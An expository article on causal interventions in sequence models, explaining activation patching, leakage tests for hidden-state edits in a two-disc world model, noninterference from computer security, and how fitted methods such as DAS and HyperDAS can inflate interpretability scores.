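# Leakage tests for causal interventions in sequence models: checking that an edit is built without the counterfactual future

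## Editing a model's hidden state to change what happens next

To test what causes a neural network's output, a researcher can change some of the numbers inside the running model and see whether its later output changes. If it does, those numbers look like a cause of the output. But the result is much weaker evidence if the researcher worked out the change from the very outcome it was meant to produce. A leakage test checks whether the researcher did this.

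### Sequence models and what they carry along

A sequence model takes in items one after another and predicts what follows. In a language model, the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a world model, they are observations of an environment, such as video frames or object positions, and the model predicts how that environment will change. A sequence model's hidden state is the set of intermediate numbers that carry what it has computed so far.

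A recurrent network keeps this state as a fixed-length list of numbers. At each step, the network combines the old list with the new observation to produce a new list, which a decoder turns into a prediction. The past can affect later predictions only through this list. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, instead computes a separate list for every token at every layer, and later computations draw on many of them. Researchers usually call the numbers in these lists activations. The editing techniques are much the same for both designs.

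A world model's hidden state summarises what has happened. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes the usual case, in which a single observation does not determine the state of the environment because, for example, an object may be out of view. The agent therefore keeps either the whole history or a learned summary of it, and a planner simulates candidate futures from there. Good predictions show that such a summary contains something useful, but not how the information is organised. Chen and Liu (2026) start from this gap in *Compact but Moving*.

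A researcher can find out what a hidden state contains by training a probe, a small classifier or regression that takes the state as input and predicts some quantity, such as the speed of a moving object. A successful probe shows that the state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) points out that a physical quantity a probe can decode may play no part in computing the model's next state. To test whether the model uses the information, the researcher has to change the hidden state, leave the rest of the model alone, and observe the output. This change is called an edit, or a patch when the researcher copies or adds values into the state.

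### Activation patching, step by step

But what should the new numbers be? Setting them to zero, or adding noise, shows whether the model breaks, and a model can break for all sorts of reasons. Activation patching takes the replacement numbers from another run of the same model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

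1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right continuation is "Paris". The researcher stores the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model receives "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen place the researcher overwrites its activations with those from the Eiffel Tower run.

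If the model now outputs "Paris", the chosen component matters for producing the answer. The researcher then repeats the third run for every component of interest, such as each attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens), to map which ones matter.

The map produced by activation patching depends on how the two prompts differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark, while pairing it with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" traces the language and may not affect the mechanism that recalls the fact. *Week 5*, a Northeastern University course page on causal methods, therefore advises building minimal pairs that vary only the thing under study. "France" and "Germany" make a good pair, but "France" and "The United States of America"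 make a bad one because they also differ in length.

A full switch from one answer to the other is rare, so researchers want a measure of degree. The usual score is

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the same measurement taken in a different run. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, use the logit of the clean answer, a logit being the raw number that a language model assigns to a candidate next token before it turns these numbers into probabilities. Zhang and Nanda recommend the difference between the logits of two answers, partly because it also picks up components that work against the right answer, which a plain probability can miss.

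Suppose the logit for "Paris" is 4 higher than the logit for "Rome" in the clean run and 2 lower in the corrupted run, a gap of 6 between the runs. If it is 2.5 higher in the patched run, the patch has moved the output by 4.5, and the score is 4.5/6 = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour.

The score can fall outside that range. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that, in a recurrent language model, a patch can push the output past the clean run or in the wrong direction. The study also takes the absolute value of the denominator. Otherwise, when the unpatched model gets the answer wrong, a patch that made it more wrong would score higher. The fraction is meaningless when the clean and corrupted runs agree, because there is no difference between them to recover.

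Patching also runs in two directions. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the activations they replace are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". If the model is given two random words instead, copying in only the neuron's output from the clean run restores "Prize", even though the input words and the head's output are still wrong. This works because the neuron's clean output was computed from correct inputs and so already includes the effects of the earlier steps. Corrupting the components one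 at a time in the clean run shows that the head, the neuron and both words are all necessary.

This is a known pitfall when mapping a network, and researchers can address it by patching in the other direction or along single paths between components. It matters much more when the experiment is meant to show that someone can steer the model.

### Two discs in a box

The issue is easier to follow in a small physical world than in sentences about landmarks. Liu and Chen simulate two discs that slide around a square box, bouncing off its walls and each other. They train a recurrent world model on the discs' positions and velocities, with a little noise added. The model's hidden state is a list of 192 numbers.

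The model receives observations at steps 0 to 4, nothing at steps 5 and 6, and one more observation at step 7, the anchor, where the edit takes place. In the factual run, the observation at the anchor contains the discs' actual positions and velocities. In the counterfactual run, one velocity component of one disc, horizontal or vertical, is higher or lower by a set amount (0.066, 0.132 or 0.264 in the simulator's units), while the positions and the other three velocity components are unchanged. Both runs share the same earlier history and the same noise, so any difference between their hidden states at step 7 comes from the changed velocity.

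After the anchor, the model runs for 12 steps without further observations, corrections or edits to its hidden state, computing each new state from the one before. This autonomous rollout is a demanding test because a velocity change doesn't alter any position immediately. Its effect builds up step by step and may determine whether the discs meet at all. The simulator's time step is 0.25, so the largest change shifts an unobstructed disc by about 0.8 units over the rollout, roughly one and a half times its diameter. An edit that altered the decoded velocity at step 7 and then faded would not produce this shift. Because the simulator is deterministic, Liu and Chen can compute exactly where the discs would have gone and compare the rollout with those positions.

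Activation patching applies directly here. The state is copied from the counterfactual run, which serves as the clean run, into the factual run. A score of 0 would mean that the discs continue on their factual course, and a score of 1 would mean that they fully follow the counterfactual run.

### When the copy supplies the answer

Now copy all 192 numbers. Write **z**<sup>F</sup> for the hidden state at the anchor in the factual run and **z**<sup>CF</sup> for the one in the counterfactual run. Liu and Chen call **z**<sup>CF</sup> the native counterfactual state, because the model arrives at it by its ordinary processing of the changed observation. The edit is the difference between the two, and adding it to the factual state gives

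**z**<sup>F</sup> + (**z**<sup>CF</sup> − **z**<sup>F</sup>) = **z**<sup>CF</sup>

The patched run starts from exactly the state that the counterfactual run was in. No observations arrive afterwards, so the two rollouts must coincide, and the score is 1 whatever the model has learned. Even a model whose counterfactual rollout sent the discs through the walls would score 1, because the score compares the patched run with the model's own counterfactual run, not with the physics. Liu and Chen include this run only to check the code that inserts the edit. The two decoded trajectories have to agree to within one millionth of a simulator unit.

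As in the Nobel example, the perfect score is not a discovery about the model, because the experimenter may be supplying the answer. To obtain **z**<sup>CF</sup>, the experimenter first ran the model on the changed velocity. The model computed 192 new numbers from that velocity, and the edit copied them into the original run. Copying only part of the difference makes the outcome less trivial, because that part may not be enough, but its values still come from a run in which the change had already been made.

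The effect of setting a hidden state to certain values does not depend on where the values came from. If patching changes the output, that is good evidence that the patched values affect it. Copying values from the counterfactual run is therefore a legitimate way to study where information is located in the state, or whether some part of the state can hold it, and it is often the most direct method.

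Wong and colleagues ask when a language model settles on an option in a multiple-choice question and when it settles on the letter to print. With probes, they can decode the position of the winning option as soon as the model has processed the last option, but they can decode the letter only close to the point where the answer appears. They then patch activations between prompts that differ in the correct letter or the correct content, to test whether what the probes found has any causal role. They can use the second prompt to build these patches because their claim is about when and where the model makes each choice.

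Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, deliberately fit an edit to the outcome. They give a language model descriptions of ethical disputes with and without a suggestion that the author is in the wrong, and train a small added network to alter the hidden state under one prompt so that the next-token probabilities match those under the other. In one of their two models, this edit closes 47.8% of the gap between the two sets of probabilities, against 20.4% for an edit trained to imitate the other prompt's activations. They use the edit to indicate where to look for the suggestion's influence. Ordinary patching of the original model then locates a substantial part of that influence at the question itself and at filler tokens such as line breaks and punctuation. Because this finding comes from patching the original model, fitting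 the edit to the outcome does not undermine it.

Also working in the disc world, Chen and Liu study how an edit propagates after it enters the hidden state. For one of their model designs, they take the starting edit from the native counterfactual state, but the edit's origin matters little for their question.

A copied state is no evidence for the stronger claim that the edit can be specified in advance. A researcher making that claim says that, given which disc to speed up and by how much, they can compute the numbers to add. This requires a rule that turns the request into an edit, and copying a state applies no such rule. The copy also has little practical use, because anyone who can obtain the native counterfactual state has already given the model the changed observation and could let it run on from there without editing anything.

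Liu and Chen require that their edit be computable without the native counterfactual state of the case under test. At test time, their procedure receives eight numbers for the current positions and velocities of the two discs, and four that specify the requested change. The edit leaks if it uses anything from the test case's counterfactual run.

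## Which information an edit may use

To decide whether an edit "uses" the counterfactual run, a researcher needs a definition based on more than which files a program opens. A program can load a file and ignore its contents, or it can use information from a file it never opens, for instance through an average computed over the whole data set.

### Permitted and withheld inputs

The construction procedure is the code, together with its fitted parameters, that computes the edit. Call it B. For each test case, the data that could reach B fall into two groups:

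- The permitted inputs, p, are what B may read. In the disc world, these are the 12 numbers that describe the discs and the requested change.
- The withheld inputs, q, are what B must not read. Liu and Chen list the native counterfactual state, its difference from the factual state, any coefficients computed from that difference, the simulator's future and all later observations.

B is free of leakage if

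B(p, q) = B(p, q′) for every p, q and q′.

Keep the permitted inputs as they are, replace the withheld ones with anything at all, and the edit must come out the same.

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, the native counterfactual state differs from the factual one by (3, 4), and the edit may change only the first number. One procedure keeps the first entry of that difference, which gives the edit (3, 0). Another multiplies the requested velocity change, say 0.2, by a factor of 14 learned from other cases, which gives (2.8, 0). If we replace the counterfactual run with one whose state differs from the factual state by (−1, 2), the first procedure returns (−1, 0), so it leaks. The second still returns (2.8, 0).

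The factor of 14 stands for what Liu and Chen learn from 1,024 fitting cases. They use the native counterfactual states for those cases, which is allowed because the equation concerns only the test case. But the fitted parameters are part of B, so the equation has to hold with the fitting included. If a test case were also a fitting case, a different counterfactual run for it would give different parameters and a different edit. B would then leak even though it never reads q at test time. Liu and Chen keep the test cases out of the fit and freeze the parameters before the evaluation.

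If B draws random numbers, the seed counts as a permitted input, so that both sides of the equation use the same draws. The ban on using q applies only to B, because scoring the rollout requires comparing it with the counterfactual trajectory.

### Noninterference

The equation comes from computer security. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced the idea as noninterference, a property of computers that people with different security clearances share. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates it: users who handle secrets do not interfere with ordinary users if nothing they do can affect what ordinary users later see. To check this, take a complete history of commands, delete every command from the users who must have no influence, and run the machine on the rest. The machine is secure if, for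 every possible history, the ordinary user's output is the same with and without the deleted commands. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, writes this as

out(u, I) = out(u, I*)

where I is the history of inputs, I* is the same history without the inputs from anyone with a higher clearance than user u, and out is what u sees. For a leakage test, the withheld inputs take the place of the secret commands, and the edit takes the place of the user's output. Goguen and Meseguer's version deletes the secret inputs, while the equation for B replaces them, but this makes little difference. If every q gives the same edit as an empty q, then any two values of q give the same edit as each other.

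Rushby contrasts noninterference with access control, which specifies who may open which file. Access control describes a mechanism, and it is easy to build a system that obeys its rules but is still obviously insecure. "The code never opens the counterfactual file" is a claim about access control. It is too weak, because the information may reach the edit by another route, such as a parameter fitted on the test cases. It is also stricter than necessary, because code that loads a whole record and discards the counterfactual half computes the same edit as code that never loads that half.

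The equation must hold for every q, which is more cases than anyone can run. For computer systems, Rushby uses a theorem, originally Goguen and Meseguer's, that reduces the condition on whole histories to conditions on single steps. Roughly, each step must update a user's view of the system using only what was already in that view, and a command from someone forbidden to affect that view must leave it unchanged. A programmer can reason about B in the same way. If no line of code passes a withheld value into anything that the edit depends on, the equation holds for every q.

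Noninterference is a property of the procedure, so a correlation in the data can neither establish nor refute it. Suppose the request is to speed up a disc towards the right. A good edit will push the hidden state in a direction that represents rightward motion, and the disc will end up further to the right in the counterfactual run. Over many cases, the edits and outcomes will correlate strongly even if B has never read an outcome, because both follow from the request.

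McLean gives a similar example from computer security. A system keeps a secret log of everything that ordinary users write to a public file. It writes each entry to the log first, so that nobody can crash the system before the log is complete. The secret log predicts the public file perfectly, one step ahead, but has no influence on it, because both contain what the user typed. McLean concludes that a breach requires a causal dependence as well as a statistical one. Statistical dependence also has no direction. If secret values carry information about public ones, the reverse is also true, so an observer can't determine from the statistics alone which way the information went.

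### No later data, or no counterfactual run

A rule against "information from the future" can mean two things. It can ban later data, so that B may read nothing from after the anchor, or it can ban the counterfactual run, so that B may read nothing that the model or simulator produced at any step in response to the change. The native counterfactual state satisfies the ban on later data but breaks the ban on the counterfactual run.

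Liu and Chen's definition of that state shows why:

**z**<sup>CF</sup> = E(o<sub>0</sub>, …, o<sub>6</sub>, o<sub>7</sub><sup>CF</sup>)

Here E is the model's ordinary processing of observations, o<sub>0</sub> to o<sub>6</sub> are the inputs that both runs share, and o<sub>7</sub><sup>CF</sup> is the changed observation at the anchor. The computation uses nothing from step 8 or later, so an edit that copies **z**<sup>CF</sup> contains no data from the future, but the copied state already determines the whole rollout.

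Liu and Chen's wording can cause this confusion. In one line, they describe the leakage test as a check that building the edit does not require data from the counterfactual future. The counterfactual future is everything after the anchor in the changed case: later inputs, later hidden states and outcomes. Read literally, the description excludes only later data, so a copied **z**<sup>CF</sup> would pass. Their rule for the procedure is stricter and excludes the native counterfactual state by name.

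Banning later data from the edit is enough to support a claim about prediction. Suppose a researcher copies **z**<sup>CF</sup>, and the discs collide in the rollout at the same time as in the simulator. The edit used no data from the collision, so the model must have produced it from the state at the anchor and its own dynamics. If the researcher had instead adjusted the edit until the rollout matched the simulator's trajectory, the collision would have helped shape the edit, and seeing it in the rollout would be much weaker evidence that the model predicted it.

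The claim that someone can work out the edit from a request needs the ban on the counterfactual run. It divides edits into privileged ones, which a procedure computes from the test case's own native counterfactual state, and addressable ones, which it computes only from the factual state, the requested change and parameters fixed beforehand. Liu and Chen compute both kinds and call the privileged one an oracle. Both have the form

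edit = **U** **c**

where the columns of **U** are a few fixed directions in the 192-dimensional hidden state (four in the main experiment) and **c** says how far to move along each. Only the source of **c** differs:

- privileged: **c** = **U**<sup>T</sup>(**z**<sup>CF</sup> − **z**<sup>F</sup>)
- addressable: **c** = **W**<sup>T</sup>**x** + **b**

The privileged formula projects the true difference between the two states onto the chosen directions. The addressable formula computes weighted sums of **x**, the 12 permitted numbers after rescaling, and adds constants. Liu and Chen use the fitting cases to choose the weights **W** and constants **b** so that the results come close to the privileged values of **c**.

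Both edits use the same directions, so running both helps to locate a failure. If the privileged edit fails, the part of the true difference along those directions was not enough to start the counterfactual course. If it succeeds but the addressable edit fails, the directions are adequate, but the weighted sums give the wrong position along them. Success with the privileged edit alone shows that the directions can carry the change, and Liu and Chen claim only that.

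Liu and Chen also describe the privileged edit as an upper bound, which is true only in a loose sense. Measured by ordinary distance, it is the closest match to the true difference, but the closest match need not give the best rollout. When they requested changes to both velocity components of a disc, models trained on such double changes gave better rollouts than models without that training, even though their addressable edits lay further from the privileged ones (a relative distance of 0.770, against 0.631 for the models without it).

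### When the present determines the future

The disc simulator is deterministic, so the permitted inputs determine the discs' whole future. The physical part of q is therefore a function of p, and no test on the recorded data can detect leakage.

A procedure that computes the edit from the discs' final positions can read those positions from the counterfactual file or calculate them from the 12 permitted numbers. Both methods return the same edit on every genuine test case, because the file contains exactly the positions that the calculation gives. Testing whether B(p, q) = B(p, q′) requires two cases with the same p and different q, and the recorded data never contain such a pair.

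Statistically controlling for p does not help. McLean considers a security model in which a system passes if secret values do not improve the prediction of public ones for someone who already knows the full public history. The secret log would arguably pass, since it adds nothing to what the user typed. In the disc world, the procedure that reads the file would also pass. Once p is known, the future adds no information, so the edit cannot statistically depend on it any further, even when the code copies it line by line. Without the control, a procedure that does not use the future would appear to leak, because its edits correlate with the outcomes.

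To distinguish the procedure that reads the file from the one that calculates, a tester can give B false futures, which are values of q that do not follow from p and that no simulation would produce. Only the procedure that reads the file will then return a different edit. The definition therefore has to cover every q, including impossible ones.

### Computing the future without reading it

The procedure that calculates the final positions passes this test. A more extreme procedure also passes, in which B contains a copy of the world model and the record of earlier observations. B can add the requested velocity change to the observation at the anchor and run the model for one step to obtain **z**<sup>CF</sup>. This uses no withheld information, and supplying a false future will not change B's output. Yet the edit is numerically identical to the copied difference that gave a perfect score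 by construction.

McLean found the same gap in noninterference. A program that generates cryptographic keys turns an ordinary input, the seed, into a secret output, the key. If someone added a public channel that repeated every key, the system would still satisfy noninterference because it has no secret input. Noninterference covers withheld inputs, but not results that a program derives from permitted ones. The developers of a system called LOCK added separate access rules to their noninterference model to address this problem.

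An experiment on hidden states needs a similar addition. The researcher has to specify what B may compute with as well as what it may read. This matters most when the procedure is powerful enough to compute the answer. Liu and Chen's B has neither the world model nor the earlier observations, and it can only form weighted sums of 12 numbers. Without such a limit, the absence of leakage still shows that someone can produce the edit on request, but not that there is any shorter way to produce it than running the counterfactual.

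### Requests that name the outcome

Liu and Chen's requests specify a cause, a change in velocity at step 7, but not its consequences. A researcher can also request a consequence, for example that a language model end a line of verse with a particular word. That word is then part of p, so B may use it without leaking.

If the line ends in the requested word, the edit has done what the researcher asked, but the result is less informative because the word came from the request. A crude edit that raised the word's logit at every step might also produce it. It is more informative to check what the request left open, such as whether the earlier words now lead up to the new ending. A score should therefore measure what p specifies separately from what it leaves open. Liu and Chen do this in the disc world with one measure that compares the decoded velocity at the anchor with the requested value,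 and another that covers the 12 later states and excludes the anchor.

A request can also carry withheld information into B. Suppose the researcher runs the model on a changed prompt, sees which word it puts at the end of the line, and then requests that word. B reads only p, and the equation holds, but p now contains information from the counterfactual run. Rushby discusses a comparable case in security, an encryption device with only two approved channels, one that encrypts the body of a message and one that passes the address in plain text. A rule about which channels are permitted does not determine what may travel along them, and Rushby treats that as a separate problem.

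For edits, the remedy is to count the step that produces the request as part of B, so that the equation must hold from that step on. The researcher can fix the requests before running any counterfactual, or draw them at random from a list. The risk is small in the disc world. Liu and Chen check their requests for double changes against the difference between the factual and counterfactual physical states at the anchor, but that difference contains only the requested change.

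### Inferring the noise behind a sentence

Language models usually generate each token by sampling from the probabilities they compute. This makes it hard to say how a particular sentence would have read if someone had edited the model first. A new sentence sampled from the edited model may differ from the old one only because the random draws were different. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) keeps the draws the same. Its method uses the factual future, which neither privileged nor addressable edits have access to.

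A model's random choice of token can be rewritten as a deterministic choice with added noise. An independent random number is added to the logit of each token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest total is chosen. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)), each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigns it. For a given model and prompt, the noise then determines the whole sentence.

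For an existing sentence nobody knows the noise, so Ravfogel and colleagues infer it in hindsight. At each position in the sentence, their algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the original model's logits for all tokens.
2. It draws a total for the token that actually appears, from the distribution that the highest total follows.
3. It draws a total for every other token, with the restriction that it must stay below the winner's.
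4. It subtracts the logits from the totals, which leaves the noise.

The edited model then writes its own sentence with this noise, and with fresh noise if it runs past the end of the original.

Suppose the original model gave "Paris" a logit of 2 and "Rome" a logit of 0, and the sentence contains "Paris". The algorithm might draw noise of 0.5 for "Paris" and 1.5 for "Rome", which is consistent with the sentence because the total for "Paris" is 2.5 and the total for "Rome" is 1.5. If an edit moves both logits to 1, the totals become 1.5 and 2.5, and the counterfactual sentence contains "Rome". If a weaker edit moves them only to 1.8 and 0.2, the totals are 2.3 and 1.7, and "Paris" stays.

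This method violates the rule against using later data, because it uses the whole factual sentence, but it does not need the edited model's sentence in advance, so it complies with the rule against using the counterfactual run. The edit itself need not depend on the factual sentence. Information from that sentence enters through the noise during the run after the edit.

Whether that is leakage depends on the claim. If the question is how this particular sentence would have read, the edit may use the factual sentence. But if a researcher wants to show that an edited model would leave the rest of a text intact when generating on its own, the factual continuation has to be withheld, because the inferred noise pulls the new text towards it. For example, if an edit changes nothing, the model reproduces the original sentence word for word with the inferred noise, but would probably write something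 else with fresh noise.

In one experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues use MEMIT, a method for changing a stored fact by altering a model's weights, to make the language model GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They then generate counterfactuals for 75 sentences that mention both the Louvre and Paris. The Louvre is in Rome in 54.6% of the results and still in Paris in 45.4%. These figures do not measure how often the edited model would name Rome in fresh text, because the noise came from the original sentences, where "Paris" was the selected word, and so favours "Paris" again.

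The answer also depends on the assumed form of the noise. For example, a model might write "heads" when a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.5, and "tails" otherwise. After an edit, it might keep that rule or reverse it. Both versions write "heads" half the time, so sampling from the edited model cannot distinguish them. But they give opposite counterfactuals for any particular draw. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other noise models would fit a language model's probabilities equally well, and defend theirs mainly by citing its long use in research on how people choose. The problem does not arise in the disc world, because both runs share known noise.

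## Edits fitted to the outcome they should cause

A leak is hard to spot when a test case was used in fitting the procedure that constructs an edit. The finished code contains a fitted value, such as a direction, a layer number or a scaling constant, and nothing in the code's inputs shows where that value came from.

### Learning from other cases

Most edits come from data. In a common method, the researcher runs the model on many pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, subtracts the factual hidden state from the counterfactual one in each pair, and uses the average difference as the edit for new cases. This is ordinary training as long as the average includes no test pairs.

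Contamination is worst when the average is taken over few pairs and they differ a lot from each other. Suppose each pair's difference has a part common to all pairs, with squared length 1, and a part peculiar to that pair, with squared length 20. The dot product of the average with a case's true difference measures how well the two match. With ten pairs in the average, a case from outside scores about 1, all of it from the common part. One of the ten scores about 1 + 20/10 = 3, because a tenth of its own peculiar part is in the average. With 1,000 pairs, the advantage of being included shrinks to 0.02.

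Researchers also choose which layer to edit, and choosing it by test results can leak information about the outcomes. Suppose an edit works half the time at each of 32 layers, and a researcher tries them all on the same 100 test cases. Chance alone typically moves each score by about five percentage points. If the errors at different layers were independent, the best layer would score about 60%. Neighbouring layers tend to err together, so the best score is usually lower than that, but it still overestimates how often the edit will work on new cases.

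The strength of an edit can also be fitted to the outcome. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compare several ways of steering language models. The multiplier that sets the strength needs tuning for each method and model, so they compare methods at equal distances between the original and the edited state. Choosing one multiplier on a large test set leaks little, but choosing a separate one for every test prompt leaks a great deal. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of producing the desired word by luck, someone who tries ten strengths on each prompt and keeps whichever works will succeed on about 65% of prompts (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.65, again assuming independence).

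Scaling constants usually matter less. If a researcher rescales the inputs by their average and spread over the whole data set, the test cases influence the edit, though typically very little. Computing the constants on the fitting cases alone avoids the problem and has no drawback.

### Choosing a subspace by its effect

An average of differences depends only on hidden states. A more powerful approach also uses the model's output to choose which directions to edit. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

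The main task takes four objects, split into a left pair and a right pair. The answer is "true" if the two objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "false" otherwise. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. If the network works this way, some part of its hidden state should hold the result for the left pair, and replacing that part should have the same effect as replacing the left pair's result in the algorithm.

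In one example, the base input, the one to edit, is (A, A, B, C), and the source input, which supplies the new values, is (D, E, F, F). The answer is "false" for both, because only the left pair is equal in the base and only the right pair is equal in the source. But if the source's left result replaces the base's, both pairs count as unequal and the answer becomes "true". Neither run gives that answer by itself, so copying the source's entire hidden state can't produce it.

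The edit replaces part of the base state:

**z**<sup>base</sup> + **R**<sup>T</sup>(**R** **z**<sup>source</sup> − **R** **z**<sup>base</sup>)

The rows of **R** are a few perpendicular unit vectors. The edit replaces the state's components along these directions with those from the source run and leaves everything else unchanged. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in transformed coordinates. The privileged edit in the disc world has the same form, a difference between two states projected onto a few directions.

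To find **R**, DAS minimises

L(**R**) = −Σ log P(y | base input, edited state)

where P is the network's probability for an answer, y is the answer the algorithm gives after the corresponding replacement, and the sum runs over many pairs of base and source inputs. Gradient descent changes only **R**, while the network's weights stay fixed. The desired outcome thus determines which directions the edit uses.

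Geiger and colleagues score the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of replacements after which the network and the algorithm agree. On the equality task, where guessing gives 50%, DAS reached 100% in the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer. A brute-force search over groups of individual neurons reached only 60%. These scores come from the training data, and each is the best of three runs with different random seeds. They establish that a suitable **R** exists for those cases, but don't measure how well it works on new ones.

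The same experiments give some evidence that DAS cannot fit just any algorithm to the network. Geiger and colleagues also tried to align the network with an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparing at the end. This algorithm solves the task equally well, but DAS never got above 55% with it.

How much a search can fit depends on how many parameters it can adjust. A rotation of 16 numbers has 120 adjustable parameters, and a rotation of 768 numbers, the size of the hidden states in Geiger and colleagues' language experiment, has 294,528. In DAS, the researcher decides in advance how many directions to replace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns this number too, so the desired outcome also shapes how many directions are replaced.

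### Networks that never learned the task

Repeating the fitting on a network with random weights is one way to measure how much the fitting contributes. Such a network has learned no algorithm, so any success must come from the search. Geiger and colleagues tried this on the equality task. DAS could not raise the accuracy above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large random network contains so many accidental mechanisms that the search finds some that work. Geiger and colleagues take the experiment as a check that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour from random structure. The result supports this for small networks, but it makes the random-weight baseline even more necessary for large ones.

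A rotation is fairly limited because it can only mix the numbers in the hidden state linearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) removes this limit by replacing the rotation with a reversible neural network, which transforms the hidden state into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates between runs as before, then applies the network in reverse to transform the result back.

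Sutter and colleagues prove that, under a few assumptions, an arbitrarily complex map can perfectly align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it. One assumption is that no two inputs produce the same hidden state, so the state always identifies the input. Another is that every possible output is produced by some hidden state. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore recover the input from the state, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and write a state that makes the network give that answer. The network contributes little more than a state that encodes the input and a way to turn the new state into an output.

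The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps and scored them on held-out cases. On the equality task, the most complex map scored over 80% on an untrained network in the best of five runs. They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, so that the next word should be the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to pick the recipient. With a non-linear map, the alignment was perfect even for untrained models of every size they tried.

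The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to solve the task only around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored near-perfectly at every stage of training, including the start, so its score does not show when the model learned the task. Linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely and scored near-perfectly only once training was complete.

These maps do not necessarily leak, because they can produce the edit without reading the correct answer at test time. They are powerful enough to compute the result themselves, as is a procedure that contains a copy of the world model.

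### A map that reads the counterfactual prompt

The risk is greater when the map can adapt to every case. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a hypernetwork, a second network that chooses the edit for a language model. The hypernetwork receives a description of a concept, such as "the country of a city", and the language model's hidden states for a base prompt ("Vienna is in") and a counterfactual prompt ("I love Paris"). It then chooses which tokens to pair and which directions to replace. After the edit, the language model should complete the base prompt with "France".

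Other cases test whether the edit leaves unrelated facts alone. If the description specifies a city's latitude and the prompt is about its country, the answer should still be "Austria". Sun and colleagues found that the hypernetwork could get these cases right without locating latitude. It had learned to detect a mismatch between the description and the prompt from the base prompt's hidden states, and to make no edit when it found one. This left the country unchanged, so the score was high for a reason unrelated to how the model stores latitude.

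To fix this, they hide part of the permitted data by masking the base prompt from the point where it mentions the attribute, so the hypernetwork cannot identify the question. Ordinary checks for test cases in the training data would not have found this shortcut, because it relies on a regularity that holds equally in the training and test data.

Sun and colleagues also restrict how the hypernetwork may combine hidden states. During training it can blend many tokens, which makes gradient descent possible. At evaluation it must pair single tokens one to one, and a penalty during training prepares it for this. In one comparison, hypernetworks trained with no penalty, a suitable penalty and an excessive one all scored about 94% with blended tokens, but only the one with the suitable penalty also worked with one-to-one pairs. The one with the excessive penalty had learned to build a new state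 out of many others, which Sun and colleagues consider closer to steering the model than to interpreting it.

A further restriction requires the hypernetwork to treat the two prompts alike, because a concept with a definite location should be read from and written to the same place. Without this restriction, the hypernetwork usually read from the last token of a city's name and wrote to the token before it. On RAVEL, a benchmark that scores both the intended changes and the facts that should stay the same, the unrestricted version averaged 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for an earlier method that uses a fixed token. The symmetric version averaged 76.9%, so most of the improvement depended on letting the hypernetwork treat the prompts differently, which is hard to reconcile with a concept stored in one place.

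Sun and colleagues report each method's best result from layers 10 to 15. If they chose the layer by its test score, those results are slightly too high. The training and test prompts are separate, but the data set lists 928 Nobel laureates for training and 928 for testing, which suggests that they are the same people. If so, the scores measure how well the edit transfers to new sentences about people seen in training, which is easier than transfer to new people.

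### Edits aimed at a named word

DAS fits one map to many cases. Other methods start afresh on each test case and adjust the hidden state until the model favours a chosen word. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, call their version Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI). For the prompt "The key … on the table", it changes the state so as to raise

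logit("are") − logit("is")

In the main experiments, the edit acts on the last layer, where each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. The vector **d** is the weights for "are" minus the weights for "is". A gradient step adds a multiple of **d** to the state, which raises the logit of "are" relative to that of "is" by that multiple times the squared length of **d**. Khorasani and colleagues take 30 such steps. Given enough steps, this arithmetic guarantees that "are" overtakes "is", even in an untrained model.

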